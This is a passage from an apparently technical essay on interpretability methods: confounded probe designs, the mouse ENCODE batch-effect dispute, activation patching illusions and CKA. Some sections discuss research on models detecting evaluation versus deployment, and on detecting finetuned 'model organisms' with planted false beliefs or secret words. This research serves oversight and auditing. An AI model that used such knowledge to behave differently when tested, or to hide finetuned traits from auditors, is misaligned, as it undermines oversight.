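| Norm-matched, linear | Length accounted for the linear separation | Directions differ, perhaps only by an offset |
| Centered, linear | Nothing learned, since equal means guarantee it | The estimated means do not fit the held-out books |
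| Centered, nonlinear | Means and lengths probably account for the separation | Spread or shape also differs |
| Whitened, nonlinear | Means, lengths and covariances probably account for it | Finer aspects of shape differ, such as clusters or extreme values |

The "probably" is there because a neural network can fail for lack of data or training. Adding a known difference in spread to the data would show whether the network can find one.

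Whitening is the most delicate step because it enlarges weak directions along with any rounding and estimation errors in them. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the singular values of the attention output were below 1% of the largest. Whitening would enlarge those directions more than a hundredfold relative to the strongest one. A safer alternative is to simulate normally distributed data with the same means and covariances as the real groups. If a classifier does as well on the simulated data as on the real data, means and covariances are enough to explain its success.

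Success at every step would still be weak evidence that attention and MLP blocks have distinct roles. Two different functions of the same input, even two random matrices, usually produce outputs with different means and covariances. The obvious baseline is a pair of attention blocks from neighbouring layers. If a classifier separates those just as well, the separation is not specific to attention versus MLP. A stricter test would train the classifier on some layers and test it on others, since only a difference common to many layers would transfer.

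Nobody appears to have published these tests for the separation that Ning and colleagues found. Their scaled PCA plots and cosine UMAP are an informal version of the norm-matched step, and they make it unlikely that norm alone explains the separation. Ning and colleagues didn't center the groups or train a classifier. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a nonlinear classifier would still succeed after centering, because the covariances differ far more than in the example with variances of 1.1 and 0.9. The separation in the averaged PCA plots could still be almost entirely a difference in means.

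## Is the group label tied to the property being studied?

Fully describing how two groups differ does not explain why they differ. Attention and MLP outputs come from the same tokens, so the texts cannot be the reason. But groups of prompts rarely share the same text. If all the prompts of one kind come from exams and all the others from chat logs, their activations may separate because of the property under study or because of anything else that distinguishes exams from chats.

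### Two labels that always occur together

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and worries that tests are often multiple choice. The table, which statisticians call a design matrix, describes four prompts under two designs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Prompt | Test? | Multiple choice? (crossed design) | Multiple choice? (confounded design) |
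|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For one coordinate of the activation, assume that

coordinate = b + e × test + f × multiple choice,

where b is a baseline, e is the effect of being a test and f is the effect of the format.

1. In the crossed design, the two tests average b + e + f/2 and the other two prompts average b + f/2. The difference is e, because the format cancels.
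2. In the confounded design, both tests give b + e + f and both other prompts give b. The difference is e + f.
3. The confounded data contain no other information about e or f, so the researcher can measure only their sum.

*Is it species or is it batch?* (Irizarry, 2015) illustrates this with numbers. If the two effects sum to 10, values of 7 and 3 fit the data exactly as well as 3 and 7.

A more sophisticated method cannot help, because the two possibilities produce identical data. Any calculation, linear or not, gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Collecting more prompts of the same two kinds only makes the estimate of the sum more precise.

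Some software reports the problem. In *Limma batch effect*, a question on a genomics software support forum, a user quotes the message "Coefficients not estimable: Batch", which the limma package prints when a column of the design matrix adds no information to the others. A probe gives no such warning, because the researcher supplies only one label. A regression that penalizes large coefficients gives no warning either. It would split the 10 into two effects of about 5 each because of the penalty, not the data.

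Partial confounding is less serious than complete confounding, but it makes estimates less precise. Suppose 45 of 50 tests are multiple choice, compared with 5 of 50 other prompts. If the real difference e is 3 and the format effect f is 7, the raw difference between tests and other prompts is 3 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6. A regression on both labels can recover the 3 because the labels disagree on ten prompts. But the correlation r between the labels is 0.8, which multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/(1 − r²), or about 2.8. The 100 prompts therefore give only as much precision as 36 from a crossed design. The regression also assumes that multiple choice has the same effect on tests as on other prompts, and ten prompts provide little evidence for checking that. Centering each format instead would be worse, since it would also shrink the real difference.

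### The mouse ENCODE dispute

The best-known case in genomics comes from the Mouse ENCODE Consortium, which measured gene activity partly to assess the mouse as a model for human biology. Shin Lin and colleagues reported in *Comparison of the transcriptional landscapes between human and mouse tissues* (2014) that, for many sets of genes, different tissues from one species were more alike than the same tissue from the two species. Madhusoodanan's *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?* gives the example of the mouse heart, which resembled the mouse brain or liver more than it resembled the human heart.

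Earlier studies had mostly found the opposite, and the result cast doubt on how much mice can reveal about human organs. According to Irizarry, a 2005 study had reached the same conclusion, and later work traced it to the use of different measuring chips for the two species.

Lin and colleagues knew about this kind of problem. In the older public data, different laboratories had analysed the human and mouse samples at different times, so the team sequenced new samples from 13 tissues of each species in one laboratory with one protocol.

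Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, reconstructed how the samples had been sequenced. They used the identifiers that sequencing machines write into their output files, which include the machine, the run and the lane (a channel that holds a set of samples). They found that the 26 samples were sequenced in five batches, only one of which contained both species. The other four formed two pairs, each with one human batch and one mouse batch of nearly the same tissues.

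Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first reproduced the published pattern, in which samples clustered mainly by species. After they applied ComBat with terms for batch, species and tissue, the samples clustered by tissue instead. None of the first five principal components, which together explained 56% of the variance, separated the species, but the sixth, which explained 6%, did.

### Why correction could not settle it

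The corrected plot does not refute the original claim. Four of the five batches each contained only one species, so subtracting a batch's shared effect also subtracts whatever is typical of that species. Only the mixed batch could help separate the batch effect from the species difference. If the species really differed and sequencing had added no artifact, the corrected plot could have looked much the same.

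Gilad and Mizrahi-Man acknowledged that their correction had removed most of the species effect along with the batch effect. They called the original conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong", because the design was unsuitable for the question. Irizarry agreed that neither ComBat nor any other existing correction could compensate for the design.

Vence reported in *Week in Review* that Michael Snyder, one of the original authors, was not convinced that the reanalysis affected the team's results. Lin then sequenced the samples again with species no longer tied to lane or machine, a change that reanalysis could not make, and the samples still separated by species. Irizarry updated his post to say that lane and instrument did not explain the clustering. *mouse human transcriptomics and batch effects*, a blog post from June 2015, called the new design much more reasonable and noted that matching tissues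 seemed to line up if one ignored the axis that separated the species.

However, the new run used the same prepared samples, so it could only remove artifacts that arose during sequencing. Species was still confounded with tissue preparation and sex. Reviewers of the reanalysis pointed to differences in how the tissues were prepared, and noted that, apart from ovaries and testes, the human tissues came from males and the mouse tissues from females.

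*Meta-analysis of RNA-seq expression data across species, tissues and studies* (Sudmant, Alexis and Burge, 2015) compared the two sequencing runs by checking whether each sample's closest match was the same tissue in the other species or another tissue in the same species. Depending on the normalization and distance measure, 26–50% of samples matched by tissue in the original run and 41–67% in the second. The sequencing batch had therefore distorted the data, but it did not fully explain why samples matched by species.

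The choice of tissues also mattered. When Sudmant and colleagues kept only the five tissues shared by all the studies they compared, more than half of the samples matched by tissue, even in the original run. Lin's full set of tissues was more homogeneous than the sets in earlier studies. Independent human data showed the same similarities among Lin's tissues, which suggests that the tissues really are alike and that handling was not the cause. Samples will group by species if tissues differ less from one another than the two species do.

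Sudmant and colleagues also warned that PCA can exaggerate a species difference. When most tissues in a dataset are similar, the first principal component generally separates the species, even if many samples are closest to the matching tissue in the other species. PCA plots of network components can exaggerate group differences in the same way.

Breschi, Djebali and colleagues, who included some of the original authors, reanalysed Lin's data in *Gene-specific patterns of expression variation across organs and species* (2016). They found clustering by organ for the five organs with the most organ-specific genes, but by species for the five with the fewest. In a separate dataset of six organs from seven species, organ explained 41% of the variance in an average gene's expression and species explained 31%. They could produce either pattern by choosing genes that varied mainly between organs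 or mainly between species. Whether gene activity clusters by organ or by species therefore depends on which genes and organs are analysed, and even a perfect experimental design would not have given a single answer.

Later evidence suggests that samples group more by tissue than by species in broad comparisons. *Multi‐Layer Transcriptomic Comparison Across Human, Pig, and Mouse* reports that more than 16,000 samples from 15 tissues grouped mainly by tissue in a UMAP plot. But a species offset can also be real biology. A forum post from the time of the dispute, *the species signal in transcriptome comparisons*, argues that an offset arises when different cell types of a species evolve together, for example because a mutation changes gene activity in many of them.

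### Test prompts and chat prompts

Researchers who study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, typically train a probe to separate benchmark questions from users' messages to chatbots. Unlike users' messages, benchmark questions have rigid layouts, so the probe may detect only the layout.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used prompts covering all four combinations of purpose (evaluation or deployment) and format (benchmark or free-form). Evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from three standard tests (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K). Free-form evaluation prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset of dialogues for testing reasoning. Free-form deployment prompts were users' first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova had the language model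 DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

The probes used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activation at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe was trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and free-form chat, after Devbunova matched the two sets for length. The paired probe was trained on all four cells. The table gives the share of prompts each probe labelled "evaluation" at layer 24.

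| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, free-form | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, free-form | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The last two rows show the standard probe's failure. They contain requests from the same source, but changing the format raised the share labelled "evaluation" from 0% to 94.5%. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure, not style. It was also sensitive to small details. In an early version, DeepSeek had filled in answers to some of the rewritten questions, and the probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation". Removing the answers raised this to 94–95%.

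### Whether paired training found the concept

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation, since its error on rewritten deployment prompts was only 7.2%. The probe may instead have learned to identify the prompts' source, because every deployment prompt originally came from ShareGPT and no evaluation prompt did. The study varied format independently of context (evaluation or deployment) but left source and context completely confounded.

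The test prompts came from the same four cells as the training prompts, so the test could not expose this. The probe might have learned what ShareGPT users tend to ask about. It might also have learned a different cue for each format. Among the structured prompts, only the deployment ones had DeepSeek's wording. Among the free-form prompts, the MuTual lines were shorter, because the length matching covered only the standard contrast.

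A linear probe can easily combine such cues, because activations have so many dimensions that a flat boundary can normally separate the means of any two of the four cells from those of the other two. A useful control would be to train a probe on a meaningless label that groups benchmark evaluation with free-form deployment and puts the other two cells in a second class. If the probe learned that label equally well, high accuracy on the four cells would not be evidence of a shared concept.

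Devbunova's results include a partial test on new sources. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests for testing models, so their prompts are evaluation prompts. Neither the paired probe nor the standard one labelled any of the 920 prompts "evaluation". This result is more likely if the probes learned the peculiarities of their training sources than if they learned what a test is. Even a good detector might miss many of these prompts, though, because a harmful request could pass for real misuse.

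The MuTual prompts are also doubtful examples of evaluation. Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue and describes the result as an approximation. An opening line may contain no sign that it belongs to a test, so the label "evaluation" may describe only where the text was stored.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, suggest that models' reliance on format varies with their size. They asked six models whether prompts were tests and why. Format and artificial-looking details accounted for more than 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60% near 12 billion. One of their two datasets contrasts maths problems from GSM8K with conversations from WildChat, so context and source again vary together. They acknowledge that a model's explanation may not match its internal computation.

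A stronger design would include both contexts for each source. A researcher could write one version of a chemistry question as an exam item and another as a student's request for homework help, then do the same with questions from ShareGPT. The researcher should then test the probe on sources that were not in its training data. Lee and colleagues' comparison of hallucination directions between datasets had the same weakness, because the type of hallucination varied with the dataset.

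### Comparing the probe with the words alone

An easy way to check for confounding is to train a classifier on the text without using the network. If word counts predict the label perfectly, they are enough to explain a perfect score from an activation probe.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, used such baselines in a study of moral questions. Each scenario came with a question about a rule ("Given the social rule that...") and a question about consequences ("Considering the outcomes and effects..."). Shi balanced the type of question against the correct verdict, so a probe could not identify one from the other. But each type still had its own template wording, so Shi also wrote 32 test items with new phrasings. The table gives each classifier's accuracy at identifying the type of question, with activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

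| Classifier | Original templates | New phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted counts of single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Weighted counts with word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Hand-written keyword list | 0.879 | 0.750 |
| Activation probe | 1.000 | 0.594 |

The perfect score on the original templates is therefore no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond wording. On the new phrasings, the probe did better than the word counts. Shi calls the advantage modest but takes it as a sign that the probe generalizes somewhat beyond them. Even this claim is too strong for the data, because an accuracy of 0.594 is 19 correct out of 32, and random guessing would do at least as well about 19% of the time.

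Another of Shi's experiments suggests the same thing. Shi trained probes with one of the four sources left out, then tested them on that source. Accuracy was at least 90% for three of the sources but only 51.7% for the fourth. Shi attributes the failure to the fact that both types of question in that source began with the same words.

When a text baseline is perfect, the data cannot show whether the network represents the concept. Even when the baseline fails, the probe may have found something other than the concept. Word counts fail on new phrasings partly because the new words were missing from the training data, whereas a network may represent "rule" and "regulation" similarly, so a probe could transfer by recognizing synonyms. The keyword list beat the probe on the new phrasings without using a network, which shows that matching related words can be enough to classify them.

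### Where the batch analogy holds and where it breaks

Prompt sources closely resemble laboratory batches because the grouping is an accident of how someone collected the data, and a different design could have avoided the confounding. The attempted repairs are also similar, since each dealt with a confounder that someone had already noticed. Lin's second run separated species from sequencing lane but not from tissue preparation, and Devbunova's rewriting separated context from format but not from source. Irizarry recommends randomization because researchers cannot always predict what will introduce unwanted variation. For prompts, this could mean taking one pool of requests and randomly choosing which ones get the exam version. The original topics, sources and lengths would then differ between the groups only by chance.

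Balanced designs are also much easier with a network than in a laboratory. Tissue runs out and each sequencing run costs money, but a researcher can run the same prompt in every template, at every position and on every model for very little money. Researchers can therefore use paired designs, in which every request appears under both conditions. If an activation is the sum of a part due to the request, a part due to the condition and a part due to their combination, subtracting one member of the pair from the other cancels the first part exactly, even if the researcher doesn't know what it contains.

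Pairing does not remove differences that the conversion itself introduces. If a language model writes only one member of each pair, its phrasing is confounded with the condition. One remedy is to have the same model rewrite the other member too, without changing that member's format.

Some properties are also hard to cross with wording because they depend entirely on the words. A researcher cannot turn a false statement about geography into a true one without changing the text, and a question about consequences has to mention them somehow. In these cases, the best a researcher can do is use each word equally often under both labels, or test the probe on wordings that were not in its training data.

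The analogy does not hold for components and layers, because nobody can assign an attention block's output to the MLP group. A block's average output is a property of that block, so a column for the block's identity and a column for its offset would be identical in every possible dataset. A tissue sample's species is also fixed, but Lin could move a mouse sample to another sequencing lane without changing its species. Component outputs have no equivalent of the lane, because the researcher usually reads all of them from the same run of the model with the same code.

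No choice of prompts can therefore separate a block's offset into technical and meaningful parts. A researcher can still change an offset while the model runs and measure the effect on the output.

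## Does the rest of the network use the offset?

Changing an offset while the model runs shows whether the output depends on it. The result can be hard to interpret because moving a constant from one part of a network to another sometimes doesn't change what the network computes.

### When a later bias can absorb a constant

Suppose an activation x contains an added constant c, and the next step is linear, with weights W and bias b. The result is

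W(x + c) + b = Wx + (Wc + b).

Removing the constant c and changing the bias from b to Wc + b leaves the network's output the same for every input. The size of c at this point therefore means nothing by itself. For example, an attention block's output bias could supply the same constant as biases in its value vectors. A plot of value vectors would show an offset in the network with value biases and none in the network that uses the output bias instead, although both compute the same function.

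Normalization breaks this equivalence in the residual stream, because RMSNorm rescales the vector according to its length, and the constant adds to that length. If the content has length 1 and a constant of length 10 lies at right angles to it, the total length is √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05. After normalization, the content is about ten times smaller than it would be without the constant.

Larger weights in the next step could make up for that only if every input shrank by the same factor. Content of length 1 and content of length 2 come out of RMSNorm equally long without the constant, but with it the second comes out 1.97 times as long as the first, because the total length is nearly the same for both inputs. Once normalization has erased this difference, no later weights or biases can recover it.

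Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that LayerNorm's scaling factor varies little between examples in a trained model, so LayerNorm is close to linear. For ordinary inputs, a constant in the residual stream therefore acts much like part of a later bias. But deleting a large constant changes the scaling factor, and the model may fail because the rest of the activation comes out of LayerNorm ten times larger. Holding the factor at its original value during the deletion would separate the effect of losing the constant from the effect of this rescaling.

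### Three replacements for a group's mean

An activation in group A is the group's mean plus an individual remainder. A researcher can keep the remainder and replace the mean.

| Replacement for A's mean | What a change in the output suggests |
|---|---|
| Zero | The network depends on a constant here, which may be the same for all groups |
| Overall mean | The network depends on how A differs from the average |
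| Mean of group B | The network depends on the difference between A and B |

Replacing a group's mean with zero is the crudest test, because it also removes whatever all the groups share. For instance, setting massive activations to zero ruined LLaMA2-7B, but the model worked as well as before when they were set to their average values. Replacing group A's mean with group B's can give much stronger evidence. If the model then starts treating inputs from A as members of B, general damage is an unlikely explanation, because it wouldn't be expected to cause that particular change.

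This test is less useful for attention and MLP outputs. Swapping the two blocks' means within a layer still adds the same two constants to the residual stream, but in the opposite order. The swap directly changes only the MLP's input, so it tests whether the MLP depends on the attention block's offset, not whether later layers distinguish the two kinds of output.

### Moving activations between languages

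Languages are a good case for swapping means because the expected result is easy to recognize. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) used XLM-R, a model that predicts hidden tokens in 100 languages. For 88 of these languages, they computed the mean activation in each layer and the directions that accounted for most of the variation around it. The median number of directions per language was 335 out of 768.

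They first projected each language's activations onto another language's subspace, discarding all variation outside it, and the model's predictions became much worse. They then moved the same subspace so that it passed through the original language's mean. In the middle layers, the model did only moderately worse than with the language's own subspace. The languages therefore vary in similar directions there, and most of the earlier drop in performance came from using the wrong mean.

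Chang and colleagues tried to change the language of the predictions by adding μ_B − μ_A to activations from language A, one layer at a time. This substantially raised the share of predicted tokens from B's vocabulary. When they also projected the activations onto B's subspace, that share rose from 10% to 47% on average, while the share from A's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%. The initial 10% reflects tokens common to both languages. General damage cannot explain the increase, because only 5.4% of random predictions would fall in a given language's vocabulary.

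Later layers evidently use the difference between language means to select words. The much smaller shift that switched InternVL's responses to English suggests the same. However, Chang and colleagues only counted tokens by the vocabulary they belonged to and did not check whether they fitted the sentence. They also point out that web texts in different languages may cover different topics, so part of the offset could reflect topic.

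### A constant left by finetuning

Finetuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, can create an offset between two versions of the same model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that finetuning on a narrow subject shifts activations in a consistent direction, even on unrelated text.

They examined 33 "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately given a known, unusual property. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Others gave bad medical or financial advice, or kept a word secret in a guessing game. One had acquired a preference for cats from being trained on lists of numbers. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

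The researchers ran the original and finetuned versions of the model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text and subtracted one version's middle-layer activations from the other's. They averaged these differences separately at each of the first five token positions. Because both versions processed the same tokens, the choice of text could not have created an offset between them. They then interpreted the average differences in three ways.

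1. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to the vector, as if it were the last activation, and lists the highest-scoring tokens.
2. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that consists of repeated tokens. The model tends to continue the pattern with a token related to the vector.
3. Steering adds the vector at every position while the finetuned model answers ordinary requests.

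For a model finetuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned tokens such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead. At the most informative position, the average share of Patchscope's top 20 tokens that were relevant to the finetuning subject ranged from 20% to 80% across organism types and models.

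The researchers also gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could send five prompts to the two versions of each model. It identified the broad purpose of the finetuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The trace remained readable when the researchers compared the finetuned model with a version from before its chat training, although that difference also included the effects of chat training.

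### Testing whether the trace matters

Being able to read the offset does not establish that the model uses it. Minder and colleagues therefore ran both versions side by side and, at every position, replaced the finetuned activation h_ft with

h_ft − [δ·(h_ft − h_base) / ‖δ‖²] δ,

where h_base is the original model's activation and δ is the average difference. The new activation has the original model's component along δ and is otherwise unchanged.

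Minder and colleagues removed the shift along this direction in versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 finetuned on false facts. Prediction loss on the finetuning data rose in all three, so the models were using the direction there. On unrelated text, loss fell for Qwen and Llama, so the shift had been making their predictions worse. Minder and colleagues interpret the shift as overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes reduces the loss during training, and it persists when the text is about something else.

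The replacement also removes any difference along δ that varies from token to token, so it is better evidence that the direction matters than that the constant offset matters. Subtracting δ from every activation would test the constant offset alone.

A rise in loss also needs a baseline, because almost any change to an activation could raise the loss somewhat. Minder and colleagues ran the original model on chat data, picked two token positions at random and subtracted one activation from the other. They repeated this 64 times and used the resulting vectors in place of δ. These vectors come from the model's own activations, so they probably lie in directions that it uses. This is a stricter control than the random directions in Lee and colleagues' hallucination experiment, since later layers may barely respond to a random direction.

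The baseline effects were close to zero for Qwen and Llama but noticeably higher for Gemma 3. The researchers attribute this to a broad divergence between Gemma's original and finetuned activations, so that restoring the original value along almost any direction mixes two different representations and disrupts the model. On unrelated text, replacing the component along δ raised Gemma's loss slightly, but no more than the baseline vectors did, so the test cannot show whether the offset itself helped or hurt there. On the finetuning data, δ still had a far larger effect than the baseline vectors.

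### Causally active, but possibly an artifact

If the offset comes from training on a single subject, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 finetuning samples and added between a tenth and twice as many samples of unrelated web text. Adding a tenth as many weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of finetuning data and web text, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the broad subject. The smallest addition reduced Llama's trace to baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

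Finetuning on a moderately wide domain left a weaker trace that was still partly detectable. The researchers found little or no trace after broad finetuning of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot. The strength of the offset in model organisms therefore seems to depend on how researchers make them.

Researchers often use model organisms as stand-ins for models that acquire a behaviour during ordinary, varied training. A detection method that works on organisms by picking up the offset might fail on those models. The offset is therefore a nuisance in these studies, even though it affects the model's predictions, but it is the main clue for an auditor who wants to find out what data someone used to finetune a model.

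### Success through an unused pathway

An intervention can also produce the expected output through a pathway the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output normally comes entirely from the third.

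Activation patching copies all or part of an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0).

1. The hidden units hold (5, 0, 5) in the first run and (1, 0, 1) in the second.
2. The difference is (4, 0, 4), and its component along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding this component gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

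The patch appears to have transferred the input perfectly, but the third unit is still 1. The direction combines two units. One differs between the runs but has no effect, and the other could have an effect but never varies.

The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone. The model should supply "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that represents which name came first. DAS adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as desired. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model favours the wrong name on average.

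| Location | Whole activation | DAS direction | DAS direction without its unused part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

For a direction in the MLP, the unused part is the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct preference, but patching one direction nearly halved it. Most of that effect depended on the unused part. In the residual stream, the unused part is the part that three attention heads important for this task do not read, and removing it made little difference. The researchers also found an MLP direction with an even larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is weak evidence about what the trained MLP does.

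### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label and regarded such directions as facts about how networks distribute information. They argued that the correct direction in the three-unit network, (0, 0, 1), would also count as an illusion under the same test. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so it produces only 20% of the intended change.

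The 20% figure depends on patching with a vector of length less than 1. Patching along a subspace normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remaining part to that length restores the full output of 5. The same is true of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), so Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network, though not for the reason they give.

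Wu and colleagues also questioned the size of the effect in GPT-2. The MLP direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this reduction is still large for one component, because several components contribute to the answer and three such effects would change it. Wu and colleagues' objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Each direction in that experiment came from a single pair of facts, so it may well have been overfitted.

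Another interpretation is that the MLP contains two meaningful signals that normally cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights. They recommend patching the residual stream, which earlier components cannot bypass, and checking both whether a patch works and how.

### Hidden pathways and differences between means

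Swapping whole group means is less risky than searching for a direction. In the three-unit network, moving from inputs of 1 to inputs of 5 would add (4, 0, 4), which gives exactly the natural activation. In a network with a nonlinearity, the result isn't guaranteed to be a natural activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small counterexample with two activations in each group. Three units process each activation, and the network assigns it to group A if the sum of the units is above zero.

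| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus difference in means | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus difference in means | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the difference in means moves both B activations into group A. For the first, however, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is silent for every natural activation. The second uses unit 1, as a natural member of A does. A group's average also need not behave like a member of the group: the mean of group A has a sum of zero, so this network does not assign it to A.

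Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but an intervention could activate them by pushing later activations outside their usual range. Liu and Chen then used DAS to search for a direction that would switch "he" and "she". When the pathways produced unusual values in individual units, 81–100% of the successes depended mainly on the pathways. Distance from natural activations did not reveal the problem, because on this task successes through a hidden pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did.

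Liu and Chen then looked for the same problem in unmodified models. After each successful intervention, they reran the model with later MLP units held within their natural ranges and measured how much of the effect disappeared. Interventions that added a difference in means almost never depended on out-of-range units, with rates between 0.0% and 0.2%. This is reassuring for exchange-of-means tests, but the check can miss pathways that depend on an unusual combination of units, each within its own range. It caught at most 2.6% of successes through planted pathways of this kind, compared with 80–94% through planted pathways that pushed single units out of range. It also did not cover pathways through attention.

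Grant and colleagues stress that whether a hidden pathway matters depends on the claim. If the goal is only to make XLM-R predict French words, any pathway that works is acceptable. But the claim that XLM-R normally uses the offset to choose a language holds only if the shifted activations act as natural French ones do. Projecting the shifted activations onto the French subspace brings them closer to natural ones, but can still leave unusual combinations within that subspace.

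## Which differences between two models are meaningful?

Researchers also compare activations across models, for example to see whether networks trained on different data have learned the same thing. The activations of two separately trained models are nearly always easy to tell apart, even if the models behave identically, because nothing in training determines which coordinate a network uses for which feature.

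### What a comparison should ignore

A useful comparison of two models has to ignore changes that don't affect the function a network computes. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, swaps two coordinates of the network's activations but leaves its function the same. Training from a different random seed has a similar effect on a much larger scale. A finetuned model mostly avoids this problem because it starts from the original model's coordinates.

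*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) considers whether a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear map. If a network multiplies its activations X by weights W, then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W gives the same result for any invertible matrix A. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores all such maps. But the paper proves that any measure that does so fails when the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. With 500 inputs and 768 dimensions, for example, an invertible map can normally turn any set of activations into any other, so all models get the same score.

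The table shows which changes to one model's activations leave each comparison unaffected.

| Comparison | Adding one vector to all activations | Rotation | Overall scale | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw coordinates | No | No | No | No |
| Distance after fitting a rotation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shared nearest neighbours, by distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
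| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) is the measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed. Let X and Y hold two models' activations for the same inputs, with one row per input, and subtract the mean of each column. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The same number comes from computing the dot product of every pair of inputs within each model, which gives one table per model, and taking the cosine similarity of the two tables.

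Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks from different seeds and matched each layer to the most similar layer of another network. The match was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with CKA, compared with 1.4% and 10.6% with two versions of CCA. But a similarity measure that ignores more differences is not always better. In transformers, they found differences in scale between attention and MLP representations that CCA cannot detect.

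### Which offsets affect CKA

CKA subtracts column means, so it is unaffected by a constant that a model adds to all its activations, but an offset between groups of inputs can lower it. Suppose one model's activations vary independently in 1,000 dimensions with a variance of 1, and a second model is identical except that it shifts the activations for half the inputs by 8 in one direction. With a very large sample, CKA is 0.88. If the shift is 40, CKA falls to 0.08, although the models still differ only by a constant added to the activations for half the inputs.

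Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this result. They compared a centered set of activations with a copy in which some of the points had moved together. As the distance grows, CKA approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (‖m‖² / average squared length) × √D,

where ρ is the share of points that stay in place (at most half), m is their mean, and D is an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively occupy. The limit is low because the movement eventually accounts for nearly all the variance in the copy, so its table of dot products records little except which points moved.

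One test used two clouds of 10,000 points, each filling a 1,000-dimensional cube. Moving one cloud away from the other quickly lowered CKA below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. In another test, a subset of an image network's last-layer activations was moved in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to almost 0, while the same linear classifier remained over 90% accurate on both versions.

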